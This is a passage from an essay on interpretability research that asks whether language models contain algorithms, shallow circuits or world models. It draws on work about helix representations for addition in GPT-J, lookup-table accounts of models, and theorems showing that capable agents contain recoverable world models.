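The first coordinate gives the size of the number. The others place it on four circles with periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with T = 10, for example, 36 and 56 are at the same point because they have the same last digit.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted an internal state for the right one. Inserting the model's own state raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. A state rebuilt from the nine helix coordinates raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. A state rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

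They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. This process resembles the rotation algorithm that small networks learn when they grok modular addition. One percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough for 80 percent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real values.

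The main gap is the addition step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the network uses the formulas for adding angles, but they could not isolate this computation. They also say the method may be one of several working together. The evidence for a sum helix was weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. On other tasks the helix explained less of GPT-J's behavior, for example about two thirds of the effect when the model multiplied by 1.5.

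### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that uses the circle with T = 2 responds to whether a number is even, and one that uses the circle with T = 10 responds to its last digit. Each such neuron looks like a heuristic when examined alone, but together they appear to use one shared representation. The overlap isn't complete, because some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, which the four circles don't capture.

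Later work adds evidence of reuse. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also handles cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. At layer 18, a group of only 28 neurons uses wave-like features to compute the sum of two numbers. Steering the model's answers through such features took a strong intervention, which suggests that the features don't fully control the later computation. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that one circuit in a small model trained on modular addition handles both plain numbers and variables that stand for numbers. The model's internal states were much more alike for the two versions of a sum than for randomly paired problems.

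*Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows why we can't infer a model's mechanism from its success at a task. In models trained on addition from scratch, the representations that formed depended on how the text was split into tokens. When an answer spanned several tokens, the model had to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations appeared. When the answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation varied haphazardly with the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights.

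Premise 5 depends little on whether we call the mechanism in these models an algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Either way, the model reuses parts across many sums, as step 4 requires. We could not use a size limit to decide which description is better, because a helix and a pair of small tables both take far less room than a table of all the sums.

### A lookup table of circuits

Some observers extend this picture from arithmetic to everything a language model does. In their view, the model is a giant lookup table whose entries are shallow circuits instead of answers. A quick selection step picks circuits that suit the text, and these pass on their results in a form other circuits can use. Each pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so no circuit can take many steps.

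This would explain how a model can be very capable without the internal structure of an agent. Supporters point out that language models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to work out a complicated new plan. They also see a bottleneck between forward passes, because each token the model writes carries only about ten bits.

Critics accept much of this description but doubt that it limits what the whole system can do. AND, OR and NOT gates are about as shallow as a circuit can be, yet combinations of them can perform any computation on a fixed number of bits. Human thought may also consist of many crude steps that together achieve impressive things. If shallow circuits pass results to one another for long enough, they could together carry out a search that no single circuit implements.

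The bottleneck is also wider than one token. Through attention, a model can use internal states from earlier positions as well as the words it has written. A decision made in an early layer at one word is available to later layers at the next. Each such transfer leads to a higher layer, so a chain of steps that bypasses the written text can't be longer than the number of layers. A model can avoid this limit by writing out its reasoning. Supporters of the lookup-table view reply that general search needs long computations on a model of the world, and that passing these through text may be awkward.

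Memorization capacity also limits the size of the table of circuits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 3.6 trillion bits. If each circuit took 100 bits to specify separately, the model could store 36 billion of them. It could hold more only if the circuits shared parts, and the more they shared, the less the model would resemble a table. But a size limit doesn't show whether the model can plan, because that depends on how the circuits work together.

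*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) is about behavior instead. It claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict success better for language models than for people. One proposed test compares a model's performance at chess with its performance at a version whose rules have been slightly changed. Poor results on the changed game would show that the model's skill is narrow, but they wouldn't rule out search, since a search program tuned to ordinary chess might also do badly. The theory also needs a measure of similarity that is fixed in advance. If two tasks count as similar whenever the same general method solves both, then even a model that uses that method fits the theory.

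### Loops in a robust automaton

Another approach is to prove that a certain kind of success requires a certain kind of structure. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, does this for finite automata, which are machines that have a fixed number of internal states and read their input one symbol at a time. Here the input encodes a goal, a starting point and everything that has happened so far, and the state the machine is in when it finishes reading determines its action.

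The environment grows in stages, each of which keeps all earlier places and goals and can add new ones. A policy's performance at stage k, written P_k, is the sum of its probabilities of success over all pairs of starting point and goal. We can't infer structure from high performance at a single stage, because some finite table always comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance. The theorem is therefore about how performance grows as k increases.

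A table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes a default action d for all others. Its entries can mention only some finite number C of starting points and goals. For every other combination, it behaves exactly like a policy that always does d. At every stage, therefore,

P_k(table) ≤ C + P_k(always d).

If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every policy that repeats a single action, the policy can't be a table. It must take at least two actions, each in response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by revisiting a state, so its diagram must contain loops that help to sort inputs between those actions.

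The post counts at least two such loops, one for each action, although a single circle of states can serve both. An automaton that does one thing when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 has all the structure the theorem guarantees, and the post describes such an automaton as far from being an agent.

The theorem assumes little about size, only that the policy has finitely many states. But it also assumes that the policy succeeds in environments that grow without end, which no finite test can confirm. Harwood's bound applies to a finite test, but we can use it only if we know the program's length.

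### A world model without a size limit

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a much stronger conclusion without assuming anything about size. They instead assume that an agent is good at many goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Given a goal, the agent chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

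For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. The theorem states that an observer who only watches what the agent does can calculate an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.7 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect, and at most 0.092 if it achieves half the best possible chance of success.

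The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The agent must press the button 100 times, and its first action commits it to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. An ideal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onward. The observer repeats the task with different values of k, sees where the choice changes and concludes that the probability is about 0.7. Doing this for every state and action yields a complete model of how the environment responds.

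Richens and colleagues prove that long-range goals are necessary. If all the goals concern only what happens immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent's choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. They also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the accuracy of the recovered models. The models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

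*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act at random. For random agents, δ must be below one half, as the betting example shows. An agent that picks a bet by tossing a coin and then carries it out well succeeds half the time. That is always at least half the best possible chance, even though the agent's choice of bet carries no information about the door. The paper also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

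The theorem would also apply to a gigantic table that lists the best action for every goal and history. The table would make the same choices as any other perfect agent, so an observer could extract the same model from it. "World model" here means information that someone can recover from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses this information to plan. Their theorem therefore can't replace the size argument, which is meant to rule out tables.

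Premise 1 counts inputs rather than goals, and the theorem corrects this weakness. A robot that follows the left wall can get out of a million different mazes, but it always pursues the same goal. It couldn't go to a chosen corner and come back on request. Success at many different goals is better evidence of knowledge about the environment than success at one goal from many starting points.

### When does a network contain a world model?

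To find out whether a model exists inside a network, we have to look at more than its choices. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria for this. They require only that the network represent the current state of the world, not that it predict the effects of actions. A simple function, such as a weighted sum, must be able to read some meaningful aspect of the world from the network's internal state. They add three tests:

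- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the same thing directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, so that changing it changes the output in a predictable way.

In the addition example, a weighted sum can compute the helix for a alone from an input that specifies a, so that helix is not learned in this sense. The helix for a + b is learned, because its circles mix the two numbers in a way that no weighted sum can, but it is not emergent, because the output already gives the sum. The patching experiments suggest that both helices are causal.

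Li and colleagues do not take perfect accuracy as proof of a world model. They note that a table of move sequences could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, but that crediting the table with a model of the game would be unhelpful.

Short programs can also fail the criteria. The wall-following robot needs only to detect whether there is a wall beside it and in front of it. Its sensors detect this directly, so a representation of it would not be learned. The robot's internal state doesn't reveal the layout of the maze or where the robot is in it, so the robot has no world model of the maze. Yet its program is far shorter than a table of routes through a million mazes, produces all its answers by shared computation, and meets every condition up to step 4.

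A network that does have a world model may use it for only part of its work. Researchers found a representation of the board in a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, but closer study showed that the network also relied on brittle heuristics for its predictions. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that meeting their criteria only approximately is evidence of a world model that explains part of a network's behavior.
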